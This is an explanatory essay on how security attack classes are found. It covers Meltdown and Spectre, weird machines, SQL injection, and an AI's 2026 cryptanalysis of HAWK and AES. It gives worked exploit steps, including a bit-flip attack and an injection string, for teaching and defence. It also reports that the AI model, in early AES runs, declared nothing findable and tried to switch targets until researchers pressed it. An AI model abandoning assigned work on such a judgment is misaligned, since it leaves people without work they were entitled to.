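In *The Intel 80×86 processor architecture* (May 1995), Sibert, Porras and Lindell looked for features of Intel's processors that could undermine secure systems, and argued that hardware protection received too little scrutiny compared with software. They also warned that programs could use cache timing as a covert channel. Hackaday's *Spectre and Meltdown Attackers Always Have the Advantage* (2018) notes that the Pentium Pro, Intel's first x86 processor to use speculative execution, came out the same year as the paper. A reader could have taken the paper as a good reason to examine processors, but could hardly have derived Meltdown from it.

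The gap narrowed over the next two decades. Percival's *Cache Missing for Fun and Profit* (2005) showed that one program could spy on another through a cache they shared. From 2013, researchers found that when an ordinary program tries to read kernel memory, the processor does much of the work before blocking the read. The time it took to block the read revealed where things were in the kernel, but not what they contained. In December 2016, Ge, Yarom and Heiser reported that recent Intel processors had no effective way to clear the branch predictor, the component that Spectre mistrains.

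In *Negative Result* (2017), Anders Fogh, who analysed malware for a German security company and studied processors in the evenings, asked what happens between the moment a processor fetches a forbidden value and the moment it reports the violation. His test program tried to read a kernel address and immediately used the result to choose which location in its own memory to access. If the kernel address held 0, the program would access location A, and if it held 4096, it would access a location one page after A.

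When the kernel address held 0, location A afterwards took about 71 clock cycles to read, compared with 286 when Fogh removed the second step. So the processor had carried out an instruction that came after the forbidden read and left a trace of it in the cache. Fogh then chose a kernel address that held 4096. Location A should have been slow to read, but it was still fast. Fogh concluded that Intel's processor replaces a forbidden value with zero before anything else can use it.

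This was almost right. "Meltdown" later reported that the forbidden read often does return zero, but that repeating it until it returns something else recovers the data. Fogh had nevertheless warned that he had opened a "Pandora's box", because speculative execution clearly continued after a program had broken the isolation between itself and the kernel.

Fogh's preparation also relied partly on a mistaken explanation that other researchers shared. To bring the kernel data closer to the processor, Fogh used an instruction that, according to earlier research, could fetch kernel memory into the cache for an ordinary program. In *Speculative Dereferencing of Registers*, Schwarzl, Schuster and colleagues (2020) found that the earlier papers had measured the effect correctly but misidentified its cause. The kernel itself was speculatively following addresses that the program had left in the processor's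 registers.

By July 2017 a careful reader could therefore have predicted that Meltdown might be possible, and Fogh did. But reading couldn't show whether it worked, because Intel's manuals didn't describe what the chip did in that interval. Someone had to measure it, and the first measurement, though competent, gave the wrong answer.

These forerunners are easier to recognise now that we know what they led to. Lampson's list of leaks also included the bill for a service, which has not become a recognised class of attack, and nobody has counted the other warnings that came to nothing. A reader in 1973 or 1995 would have had little idea which of the many leads to follow.

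### Four reports within months

Jann Horn, a 22-year-old researcher on Google's Project Zero team, found both Spectre and Meltdown in April 2017 and told Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June, according to the Taipei Times (2018). Kocher found Spectre separately. Project Zero lists ten other people who reported one or more of the flaws before they became public. Intel told one group of them, at Graz University of Technology in Austria, that theirs was the fourth report (Gruber 2018, quoting *Wired*). Kocher called the timing "a crazy coincidence" and said that someone could have found the flaw years earlier.

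If four teams had each been equally likely to make their discovery in any year from 1996 to 2017, the chance of all four doing so in the same year would be 1 in 22³, or about 1 in 10,600. So something they had in common must have made 2017 a likely year.

The Graz team had an extra clue. Its members had designed KAISER, and were surprised at how hard large companies were working to get it into Linux. They concluded that it must protect against something much worse than the leak they had designed it for. Fogh had suggested the idea to them in March, but they had been too sceptical and too busy to pursue it. They changed their minds when they learned that other people took the problem seriously. Excluding the Graz team, the calculation still gives odds of only 1 in 484.

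Fogh (2018), in *Behind the scenes of a bug collision*, compares the research to mapping an unknown country. Researchers all start from the same published map, so they see the same gaps and head for the same places. By the end of 2016, Meltdown was a single gap surrounded by known territory. Hackaday adds that researchers also converged because caches had become so much faster than main memory that the difference in timing was easier to see.

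Schneier on Security's *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks* (2018) explains the twenty-year delay more simply, saying that people who could have found such flaws were busy finding ordinary ones in software. Fogh's account fits this well. Fogh's employer couldn't earn money from processor flaws, so Fogh worked on them in hotel rooms, during other people's conference talks, and in July, when a climbing partner's injury left Fogh more free evenings. A friend's encouragement also mattered, because Fogh didn't believe the attack would work.

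Some of the twelve years between Percival's attack and Horn's were necessary, since each paper built on measurements in the one before, but most seem to have gone to human scheduling, publication and doubt. An attacker with a computer, plenty of time and a willingness to test unlikely ideas could have gone through the same steps much faster. This supports the premise that a more capable attacker would find new classes sooner, although this class is one that humans did find.

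### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Researchers have measured more systematically how often different people find the same individual flaw. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris (2017) examined public records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in widely used software, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers and Android. They estimated that 15% to 20% were discovered independently by at least two people within a year. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart (2017), of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied a private collection of about 200 zero-day exploits. They estimated that outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7% of the underlying vulnerabilities in a year.

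The two estimates differ partly because they count different things. Herr, Schneier and Morris counted cases in which two people reported the same flaw to the software's maker. Ablon and Bogart compared a secret collection with public disclosures, so they couldn't count flaws that another government or criminal group had also found but kept secret. The searchers also differed. Browsers attract many bug hunters who use similar tools and compete for the same rewards, while people who collect exploits want flaws that others are unlikely to find. Each rate describes the overlap between two particular groups, and neither can be applied to a searcher with very different abilities.

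The overlap also gives an estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds 10 flaws in a program and another finds 8, and 4 flaws are on both lists. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, or 40%. If its 8 finds are also 40% of all the flaws in the program, the total is 8 / 0.4 = 20. The teams have found 14 between them, so 6 are left. Biologists use this method, known as capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

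The calculation assumes that the flaws the first team found were no easier for the second team to find than the other flaws. This assumption fails when both teams read the same papers. Suppose the program really has 50 flaws. Ten are close to published work, and each team has a 60% chance of finding each one. The other 40 are in places where few people look, and the first team has a 10% chance of finding each of these, while the second team has a 5% chance.

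| | Number of flaws | First team finds | Second team finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to published work | 10 | 6 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Elsewhere | 40 | 4 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 50 | 10 | 8 | 3.8 |

On average, the teams' counts are almost the same as before, so the method again gives an estimate of about 20 flaws, when the true number is 50. Nearly all the overlap comes from the ten easy flaws, and it makes the search look more complete than it is.

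Teams that avoid each other's subjects cause the opposite error, because they overlap less than chance would predict. Avoiding overlap seems hard in practice. In 2015 Fogh told Daniel Gruss, a Graz researcher, not to worry about competition on one attack because Fogh was busy with another, but Gruss's team was working on both.

The method can fail badly, as it did with Spectre and Meltdown. Horn found two attacks, and the other teams together found the same two. The formula gives 2 × 2 / 2 = 2 attacks in total, which implies that none were left to find. By November 2018, researchers had found seven more, Schneier on Security reported. These were variants, but the estimate would have missed a new class for the same reason.

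### Ideas, measurements and automated search

Some attack classes required little more than an idea. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton worked out their fault attack on paper, and anyone with the published description of RSA could have done the same. Kocher and Shacham each needed a computer, but the facts they needed about it were easy to obtain.

The closest recorded case to researchers predicting a leak from documents and others then finding it in a product began in 2021. A group of computer architects read proposals and patents for making processors faster, and worked out which ones would leak data if a manufacturer built them. One was a prefetcher that treats values in memory as addresses and fetches whatever they point to. The following year, researchers found a prefetcher of this general kind in Apple's M1 chip, and in 2024 the GoFetch attack used it to extract encryption keys.

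The discovery of Rowhammer depended much more on measurement. Designers knew that memory cells could disturb their neighbours, but finding out whether an ordinary program could cause this in chips on sale required testing those chips. Yoongu Kim and colleagues built equipment to test 129 memory modules and caused errors in 110 of them. Manufacturers don't publish the layout of their chips or the details of their defences, so later researchers have had to reverse-engineer both.

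Automated search can replace some of this labour. Fogh, frustrated with analysing the processor by hand, wrote a program called Covert Shotgun to look for covert channels automatically. In 2023 Tavis Ormandy of Google found Zenbleed, a flaw that leaked data from certain AMD processors, with a fuzzer that generated random programs. It ran each program once normally and once with extra instructions that made the processor finish every step before starting the next. Both runs should give the same result, so any difference pointed to a flaw in the processor. Blacksmith, a fuzzer for memory chips, tried irregular access patterns and in 2021 flipped bits in all 40 modules tested, despite the manufacturers' defences against Rowhammer.

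Other tools start from a description of a known attack. A month after Spectre and Meltdown became public, The Register's *Hate to ruin your day, but... Boffins cook up fresh Meltdown, Spectre* (2018) reported that researchers at Princeton and the chip designer Nvidia had automatically generated new versions of both. The new versions got their signal from the way processor cores keep their caches consistent. *Bochspwn Reloaded* (Jurczyk, 2017) describes an earlier search of Windows for places where the kernel reads the same user memory twice. A program can change the value between the two reads, after the kernel has checked it. The search led to more than 40 fixes, all for this type of race condition.

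Researchers found the seven attacks of November 2018 by a more orderly method. They sorted the known attacks by mechanism, looked for combinations nobody had tried, and tested them. They found two variants of Meltdown and five new ways of mistraining the processor for Spectre. They also reported combinations that did not leak data, including ones based on division by zero and invalid instructions.

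A search program needs a rule for recognising success, and so far people have supplied it. If the rule describes a known attack, the search finds variants of that attack. Ormandy's rule was broader, because it flagged any wrong result, but it couldn't have found Spectre, where the final results are correct. People usually discover a new class by thinking of a new rule, such as "look for traces of work the processor has undone". Machines can then do much of the remaining work. A program that could invent and test thousands of such rules wouldn't have to wait for people to supply them.

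### How much faster thinking would help

Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, gives a limit on this. It concerns a job in which only part of the work can go faster. If a fraction s of the work stays at its old speed and the rest goes k times faster, the whole job goes

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

times faster. Suppose 20% of the work of finding an attack is physical experiment that can't be sped up. Thinking ten times faster then makes the whole project 3.6 times faster, and thinking a hundred times faster makes it 4.8 times faster. With unlimited thinking speed the gain is 1/0.2, or fivefold. A search that takes humans ten years would still take two.

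Bell's wartime demonstration against the Army's cipher machines had about this split, with an hour of recording and three or four hours of analysis. Instant analysis would have made the engineers four or five times faster, but the recording would still have taken an hour unless they could have worked from less of it.

Experiments usually take up a far smaller share of the time in research on processor attacks. Fogh's test consisted of 1,000 runs, which take well under a second, in a project that lasted months. If experiments take up 1% of the time, speeding up the rest of the work can make a project at most 100 times faster. For a project like Fogh's, the share may be even lower than 1%.

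Memory chips are slower to test. Ordinary memory refreshes each cell about every 64 milliseconds, so one attempt at flipping a bit lasts about that long. A 2-gigabyte module with rows of 8 kilobytes has 262,144 rows, and trying each of them once takes about 4.7 hours. Testing 129 modules one after another would take 25 days, but someone with 129 test machines could finish in 4.7 hours. Buying more machines can therefore save much of the testing time that thinking can't.

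The fivefold limit also assumes that a better researcher would run the same experiments. The forbidden value did not come through in Fogh's test, but that didn't rule out that it sometimes would. A researcher who saw this at once and repeated the test could have saved months. More intelligence can therefore reduce the time spent on experiments as well as on thinking. Amdahl's law can't be used to calculate by how much, so it is a less firm limit on an attacker who thinks better than on one who only thinks faster.

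### HAWK-256 and seven-round AES

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes results from July 2026 in which an AI, Mythos Preview, improved the best known attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. Each result cost about $100,000, and neither required a physical experiment.

HAWK is a method for signing messages that its designers intended to withstand quantum computers. It had reached the third round of NIST's selection process after two years of expert review. Mythos Preview found, developed and checked a better attack in about 60 hours. HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the attack uses a symmetry of that lattice. The discovery built on earlier research, which had proved that anyone who could efficiently find such a symmetry could attack the scheme, but hadn't established whether HAWK's lattice had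 one that could be found efficiently.

For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the attack reduces the work of recovering a key from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. At a billion steps a second, that cuts the time from 585 years to less than five minutes. The Hacker News (2026) points out that HAWK-256 exists only as a target for researchers, and that the versions meant for use are HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024. Those are still impractical to break, but HAWK's keys would have to double in size to regain their intended strength, which removes much of its appeal. Its designers withdrew the scheme from the process, according to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026).

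The other target was AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Its 128-bit version encrypts data in ten rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to judge the full cipher's security margin. The best attacks on seven rounds use a huge lookup table of intermediate results. In one stage, the attacker had to try 256 possibilities for an unknown value. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker can skip the guess. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but the model partly offset this with other shortcuts, and the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessors. It still requires the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, far more than anyone could obtain.

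The humans contributed little of the mathematics. The person who supervised the HAWK work knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on keeping track of ideas and choosing software. For AES, a researcher built the framework the model worked in and then had to push it to keep looking. In early runs the model reported that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher, and it later tried to switch to another one. The researcher sent three substantive prompts over the three days that led to the main idea, in effect telling the model to keep the same target and look for something hard. One of the model's agents in the HAWK project also dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. The Graz researchers and Fogh had similar doubts about Meltdown.

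The model took about a week to find the AES result, and two researchers then spent nearly a month confirming that the method was correct. Even if the discovery had been instantaneous, the project would have taken about four weeks instead of five, a speedup of only 1.25 times.

An attacker would rarely face this delay, because a practical attack can be tested by using it. Anthropic's researchers had far less trouble checking the HAWK attack, which they could run from start to finish. The same was true of a later attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best published method needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages, while Mythos Preview's needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and recovers keys on a desktop computer. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) calls the HAWK and AES results "very different in quality".

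The AES attack extends a long series of papers on the same technique, and the HAWK attack applies only to HAWK, so neither is a new attack class. In both cases, people had already defined the problem and the measure of success. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) describes the results as early but worth watching. The results are strong evidence that an AI can come up with an idea experts had missed, but weaker evidence that it would think of a question nobody had asked.

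They are also weaker evidence about hardware, where the fact that determines whether an attack works may not be in any document. How much this matters depends on the kind of leak. Fogh's experiment needed only an ordinary laptop processor, and an AI agent that can run programs on a similar machine could carry out thousands of such tests without human help. The agent would also need instruments, samples of the right chips, and people or robots to connect them if it were to discover leaks through power use, sound or disturbed memory cells.

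## Weird machines and the theory of why programs stay exploitable

Return-oriented programming turns a victim's own code into a computer that the attacker can program. Exploit writers noticed that many other attacks do something similar. The resulting computer is called a *weird machine*, a name that *What are Weird Machines?* traces to a 2009 talk. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026) lists some built from surprising parts of a system, including the headers of ordinary program files and the way a processor handles missing pages of memory. In December 2017, the security researcher Thomas Dullien defined the idea formally and proved results about it in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*.

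### Intended states and weird states

A finite-state machine has a fixed set of states and rules for which input moves it from one state to another. A turnstile, for example, is locked until someone inserts a coin, then unlocked until someone walks through. Dullien treats all real software as finite-state machines, since computers have finite memory. The programmer has a particular machine in mind but only a general-purpose computer to run it on, so they write a program that makes the computer imitate that machine.

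The computer can be in many states that the intended machine doesn't have. Dullien calls a state *sane* if it represents a state of the intended machine, and *transitory* if the computer is partway between two sane states and will reach the second whatever the attacker does. He calls all other states *weird*.

A programming mistake, a hardware fault or a damaged file can put the computer into a weird state. The program usually doesn't detect this, so it keeps responding to inputs with steps meant for sane states, and each input changes memory in a way nobody planned. The attacker can treat these inputs as instructions for a new machine, with the victim's memory as its data. An exploit is a program for this new machine that breaks one of the intended machine's security rules.

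Nobody designed these instructions, so the attacker has to find out what they do, and they are often awkward to use. In *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks*, Dullien (2016) also objects to the habit of judging an attack by whether it is Turing-complete, because a machine that can compute anything may still break no security rule.

### A server that stores 5,000 secrets

Dullien's example is a server that remembers up to 5,000 pairs, each made of a password and a secret. Both are 32-bit numbers other than zero. A user always sends two numbers. If the first is not a password the server knows, it stores the two numbers as a new pair. If it is, the server prints the matching secret and deletes the pair. An input that contains a zero gets an error, and so does a new pair when the server is full.

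A game defines what it means for this server to be secure. The attacker writes any program and lets it exchange messages with the server. The defender then stores a randomly chosen pair, and the attacker's program continues. The server is secure if the chance that it ever prints the defender's secret is at most n/2³², where n is the total number of inputs the program sends, so the attacker can do no better than guess among about 4.3 billion values. A program that sends a million inputs, for instance, would have at most about a 0.02% chance.

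The attacker may also, once during the game, pause the server and flip any single bit in memory, except in seven cells that stand for the processor's registers. This is generous but not absurd, since Rowhammer flips bits in real memory chips.

Dullien wrote the server in two ways. The more efficient version uses linked lists. Each pair occupies a record of three cells, which hold the password, the secret and the address of the next record. The server finds a pair by following the addresses, and it keeps a second list of free records. The attack on this version goes as follows:

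1. The attacker stores three pairs, which fill cells 0 to 8. The defender's pair goes into cells 9 to 11, so the next free record starts at cell 12.
2. The attacker retrieves two of their own pairs and stores two new ones in the same places. The new record at cell 3 now contains the address of the new record at cell 6. Suppose the secret in the record at cell 6 is 77.
3. The attacker flips the last bit of that address, which changes it from 6 to 7.
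4. The attacker sends 77 as a password. The server follows the altered address and reads a record that starts one cell too late, so it takes 77 for a stored password.
5. The server prints the supposed secret and releases the record. To release a record, it writes the address of the next free one, 12, into the third cell. Here the third cell is the one that holds the defender's password.
6. The attacker sends 12 as a password, and the server prints the defender's secret.

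| Cell | Contents | Server's reading before the flip | Server's reading after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Attacker's password | Password | Skipped |
| 7 | 77 | Secret | Password |
| 8 | An address | Next address | Secret |
| 9 | Defender's password | Password | Next address |

The attack takes nine inputs and works every time. Nine guesses would succeed about once in 480 million attempts.

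The other version stores the pairs in a flat array and searches it from the beginning every time. A flipped bit gives the attacker almost no advantage. If it changes a password or secret the attacker already knows, they could have made the same change by retrieving the pair and storing a different one. If it changes the defender's password, the new password is as hard to guess as the old one. A few flips produce weird states, such as two pairs with the same password, but the server returns to a sane state once someone retrieves or overwrites the affected pair.

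Dullien's proof shows that an attacker without the flip can imitate one who has it, using at most 10,000 extra inputs. The extra inputs are needed to fill up to 4,999 places with dummy pairs and empty them again, so that a new pair lands in the right place. An attacker with the flip therefore succeeds with a probability of at most (n + 10,000)/2³². For nine inputs, that is about 1 in 429,000. (The paper claims slightly more, that the flip is worth less than one bit of advantage. The argument as printed supports this only for attacks of at least 10,000 inputs, and it relies on two lemmas that Dullien states without proof.)

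A much larger share of possible memory contents is valid for the flat array than for the linked list. Filling the array's 10,000 cells with random numbers would produce a valid set of 5,000 pairs about 99.7% of the time, because the only requirements are that the passwords differ and that no cell is zero. Random numbers would practically never form a working linked list, since every address would have to be that of a real record. The linked list therefore has vastly more weird states for an attacker to reach.

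Neither version needs to contain a programming mistake. In his slides, Dullien distinguishes a *correct* program, which can't enter a weird state through software alone, from a *non-exploitable* one, in which every weird state a given attacker can reach is harmless.

### Whether the theory predicted later attacks

Dullien argues that a defence against one way of programming a weird machine is like a ban on one idiom in a programming language, because the attacker can usually write the same program another way. On this view, people "could have easily predicted" most bypasses of early defences against return-oriented programming. He says the same reasoning should have made two later attacks less surprising. Both were attacks on *control-flow integrity*, a defence that checks each jump a program makes and allows only those the program's design permits.

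The first of the two is counterfeit object-oriented programming, which Schuster et al. (2015) described in *Counterfeit Object-oriented Programming*. Programs written in C++ group data into objects, and many objects contain a pointer to a table of the functions that apply to them. The attacker plants fake objects in memory, and the program then calls its own functions on them in an order the attacker chose. Each call comes from a place in the program that normally makes such calls and goes to the start of a real function. Many versions of control-flow integrity allow this because they don't check whether the function belongs to the right kind of object.

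The researchers built working exploits for Internet Explorer 10 and Firefox 36, and got past several defences designed specifically for C++. But they report that the attack is reliably stopped by precise control-flow integrity that uses the relationships between a program's C++ classes. This precision usually requires the source code and can slow the program down. The attack is therefore good evidence only against approximate versions of control-flow integrity.

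Data-oriented programming is stronger evidence, because it never makes a forbidden jump. *Data-Oriented Programming*, by Hu, Shinde and colleagues, gives the example of a file server that handles requests in a loop. One line of the loop adds the size of each request to a running total. The addresses of the size and the total sit in memory next to an input buffer whose length the server doesn't check. An attacker can overflow the buffer to change both addresses, making the line add any number in memory to any other. Other lines copy values or follow addresses. The attacker also overwrites the loop's counter to keep the loop running, and carries out a calculation over successive passes.

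Hu and colleagues searched nine real programs and found 7,518 usable fragments, 1,273 of which attackers could reach through known vulnerabilities. Eight of the programs had enough kinds of fragments to simulate arbitrary computation, and the researchers confirmed that two could support a complete attack of this sort. One of their three finished exploits sent instructions to the server more than 700 times.

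The theory was right that perfect control-flow integrity doesn't make a program secure. Dullien's linked-list server shows this, since the attacker steals the secret without redirecting the program's control flow. But the paper came out after both attacks, which date from 2015 and 2016, so it explained them without having predicted them. Dullien had described weird machines in a 2011 talk, so the general outlook has a better claim to have come first. Hu and colleagues note, however, that researchers had demonstrated simpler data-only attacks about a decade earlier, without any such theory.

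*Block Oriented Programming* (Ispoglou, 2018) provided a fairer test with a tool that automatically searches for data-only attacks on programs protected by both control-flow integrity and shadow stacks, which keep a safe second copy of return addresses. This fits what Dullien had written a few months before. The theory still doesn't predict which programs will be open to such attacks or how much work the attacks will take, and all of these techniques need a memory error to start with.

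### Language-theoretic security

Attackers program a weird machine through its inputs, so one defense is to control those inputs more strictly. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues propose treating a program's valid inputs as a formal language with an exact grammar. The program should check that the whole input belongs to this language before acting on it. Programmers usually write these checks by hand and scatter them through the code, so some inputs reach parts of the program that weren't written to handle them.

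The authors call their approach language-theoretic security, and they also want the language to be as simple as the task allows. A machine with a fixed number of states can recognise the simplest formats, such as packets of fixed length. Formats with nested parts, such as JSON, which web services use to exchange data, need a parser that tracks the depth of nesting. The most complex formats amount to programming languages. For some of them, whether an input is valid is *undecidable*, which means that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case.

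Problems start earlier when two programs have to interpret the same input the same way. A certificate tells a browser which website it is connected to. Sassaman, Patterson and Dan Kaminsky made up a certificate that contained the name of an attacker's site, then the names of two banks, then a wildcard. The encryption library OpenSSL reported only the first name. Internet Explorer accepted the certificate for both banks, and Firefox accepted it for any site. A certificate authority that read only the first name could have issued it to the attacker in good faith. Request smuggling similarly exploits a disagreement between two web servers about where a message ends.

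For simple grammars, an algorithm can determine whether two of them describe the same language. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) point out in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* that this problem becomes undecidable for grammars beyond the deterministic context-free class, so no tool can determine, for every pair of parsers, whether they agree. They therefore reject an old rule of internet engineering, that programs should be liberal in what they accept, because different programs end up being liberal in different ways.

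Their standard is hard to meet. They say a format exceeds it if one part determines the structure of another, as a length field does, and most network protocols have length fields. The theorem also assumes that inputs can be arbitrarily long. If a protocol limits messages to one kilobyte, a computer could in principle compare two parsers on every possible message, although there are far too many to try. In practice, the obstacle is often the number of possible messages rather than undecidability, and simpler formats help with both.

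The method is also useful to attackers. Sassaman and colleagues found the certificate flaws by comparing how different parsers read the same input, and they recommend this as a way to find clusters of zero-days at once. They concede that a provably correct parser would greatly reduce the part of a system that attackers can reach but would not make the system unexploitable.

### Weird machines made from processor timing

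Timing attacks fit badly into Dullien's definitions. Two states of a computer can represent the same intended state, so that neither is weird, yet the computer may take longer to respond in one than in the other. For example, an attacker who timed the flat-array server could tell how far it searched for an empty place, and so whether other people had stored pairs. The security game doesn't cover this leak because it includes only what the server prints. *Spectre is here to stay* argues that such leaks are a basic consequence of using one machine to simulate another, rather than bugs in particular chips.

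In *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019), Paykin, Mertens and colleagues compare a program as its author wrote it with the version that runs on the computer. They call an attack an exploit if it makes the running version do something the original could not do in any surroundings. A timing leak can count if the description of the running version includes how long it takes. They also criticise Dullien for leaving out bugs that move a program from one sane state to another by a forbidden route, as when a turnstile unlocks without a coin.

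In one example from Paykin and colleagues, a program prints a natural number, but the computer stores it as an integer, which may be negative. An attacker who supplies −5 makes the program print something the original program never could. Adding a check so that it prints nothing for negative numbers doesn't fully solve this, because the original always prints something. If it prints 0 instead, Paykin and colleagues can prove it has no exploits left.

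Evtyushkin, Benjamin and colleagues (2021), in *Computing with Time*, went further and built a computer out of timing effects. Each bit is a memory location that counts as 1 if the processor's cache holds a copy of it and 0 if not, whatever number the location contains. They read a bit by timing an access to its location, which also loads the location into the cache and so sets the bit to 1.

Speculative execution can compute a logical AND, where a location counts as 1 if it is in the cache and 0 if it is not. Suppose a processor following a wrong prediction must read location A to get the address of B, then read B to get the address of the output. It has only a short time before it detects the error. If A and B are both in the cache, it fetches the output into the cache in time. If either is missing, it runs out of time. The output is therefore 1 only when both inputs are 1.

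Evtyushkin and colleagues combined such operations to compute SHA-1, a standard function that turns data into a short fingerprint. *Bending microarchitectural weird machines towards practicality* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2024) reports that this took 26.5 minutes for a short message, and that a later design by other researchers took less than a second. Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues then wrote a compiler that turns ordinary C code into these timing operations. They used it to hide the step in which a malicious program decrypts itself, since a debugger shows almost nothing of a calculation that takes place in the cache. *Transient Architectural Execution* (Wang, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes the existing machines as very limited.

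Whoever builds one of these machines is already running code on the computer, so the machines aren't a way to break in. They matter more because they limit what a proof about a program can guarantee. Vanegue had warned in *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code* (2014) that a program can satisfy a safety proof and still do extra work in whatever the proof's model of the computer leaves out. That extra work may invalidate a proof that the program can't pass a secret to another program, but a proof that it never writes to a certain file can remain true however the program uses the cache. Evtyushkin and colleagues' claim that any such gap effectively violates the proof therefore seems too strong. Reineke's leakage contracts, which state what a processor may reveal through its timing, are an attempt to add the missing behavior to the model.

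### What the theory implies about a particular system

*How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory*, a commentary on the timing machines in Communications of the ACM, describes exploitability as endemic to computing and says that if defenders close one way into a weird machine, attackers will find many others. This is a generalisation from experience with complicated systems, and nobody has proved it. The commentary acknowledges that designers could get rid of the timing machines by giving up the complexity and speed of modern processors.

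Undecidability doesn't prove that every program is exploitable. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever stop, but a program that prints "5" and ends clearly will. Similarly, no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program is secure, but someone can choose a small program and prove that it is. Sassaman and colleagues rely on this when they ask designers to keep input languages simple.

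The proof for the flat-array server is one example, and it supports the bounded-surface reply. The attacker in the game may use any program, so the bound of (n + 10,000)/2³² applies to a superhuman attacker as much as to a human one. Greater intelligence would help only if it led to an attack that the game doesn't model.

The server's security depends on limits on what the attacker can change. An attacker who could overwrite a whole cell, rather than flip one bit, would replace the defender's password with a known number and immediately get the secret. The registers must also be protected. While the server retrieves one of the attacker's own pairs, a register holds the pair's position, and a flipped bit there could make the server print the defender's secret instead.

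Dullien believes that few programs can withstand an attacker who has enough time to prepare, and that a program's complexity favours the attacker. The linked-list server supports this, since it is only about 60 lines long and changing one bit is enough to break it, but two versions of one server can't show how common exploitable programs are. Dullien also recalls several errors, including flaws in the web server Apache and the mail program Sendmail, that much of the security community considered useless to attackers until someone exploited them.

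The flat-array program also contains a weakness that the proof doesn't cover. Dullien says the server zeroes a pair when releasing it, but the printed program zeroes only the password and leaves the secret in memory. This makes no difference in the game, because the defender never retrieves the secret. If the defender did retrieve it, an attacker could flip the last bit of the erased password, changing it from 0 to 1, then send 1 to collect the old secret. Adding one instruction to erase the secret would prevent this.

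## Closing attack classes by construction

Dullien could prove a bound for the flat-array server because its design means an attacker can change almost nothing useful by flipping a bit. Engineers have tried to do something similar for whole attack classes by designing languages, interfaces and chips in which those attacks cannot occur if certain assumptions hold.

### SQL injection

Suppose a website looks up a customer's balance by pasting whatever name the visitor types into a database command:

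`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = '...'`

If the visitor types `tom' or '1'='1`, the quotation mark after "tom" ends the name early. The rest becomes part of the command, which now selects every row where the name is "tom" or 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns everyone's balance.

In a parameterised query, the programmer writes the command with a question mark in place of a value, such as a customer's name, and sends the value separately so that it can't change the command. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on web security, explains that if an attacker enters "tom' or '1'='1" as the name, the database looks for a customer with exactly that name. A question mark can't stand for a table name, a column name or the sort order, so programs should choose those from a fixed list.

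MySQL, a popular database, has offered this method since 2004, but attackers still find programs that don't use it. CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) came after a campaign against a file-transfer product that affected thousands of organisations. SQL injection ranked second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before. A database can't detect how a program assembled a command, so it also runs commands with user input pasted into them, and one careless line of code is enough to make a program vulnerable.

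*Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) describes how Google prevents SQL injection with database libraries that accept a command only if it has a special type. Programmers can build commands of this type only from text in the program's own source code, so if someone pastes in a visitor's input, the program doesn't compile. Hundreds of Google applications use these libraries, and nobody has reported an SQL injection in them for more than a decade. The method guards against mistakes but not against malicious programmers, who could deliberately rebuild a visitor's input letter by letter from approved text.

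Many programs rely on *escaping*, which marks the quotation marks in a visitor's input so that the database reads them as ordinary characters. According to PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-1094*, its escaping functions mishandled text with invalid character codes, which let an attacker inject commands if a program passed the result to the database's command-line tool. *CVE-2025-1094* (2025), by the security company Rapid7, reports that in every scenario it tested, an attack on BeyondTrust's remote-support software succeeded only by using this flaw. SecurityWeek's *Rapid7 Flags New PostgreSQL Zero-Day Connected to BeyondTrust Exploitation* links the attacks on that software to break-ins at the US Treasury.

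Parameterised queries have also been vulnerable through the messages that carry values to the database, as Paul Gerste showed in his 2024 hack.lu talk, *SQL Injection Isn't Dead*. A number before each value gives its length in bytes, and that number can't exceed about 4.3 billion (2³² − 1). Some libraries didn't check for longer values. They recorded a value of 2³² + 10 bytes as 10 bytes long, so the database read everything after the tenth byte as new messages, which could contain commands.

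Willison (2024) notes in *SQL Injection Isn't Dead* that limiting the size of incoming requests prevents the attack, since it needs more than four gigabytes of input. Developers could also fix the libraries without changing the applications that used them. RustSec's *Binary Protocol Misinterpretation caused by Truncating or Overflowing Casts* records such a fix for one library, sqlx. Engineers at Google likewise say that safe libraries in general can't rule out an unforeseen class of attack, but let developers fix it in one place or a few.

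### Memory-safe languages

In C, an array is little more than the address where it starts, so a program that reads the 300th item of a 16-item array gets whatever is in memory at that distance from the start. Memory-safe languages such as Java, Go and Rust store the array's length beside it and compare every position with that length. If the position is outside the array, the program reports an error or stops. Kern writes that this check often takes very little time.

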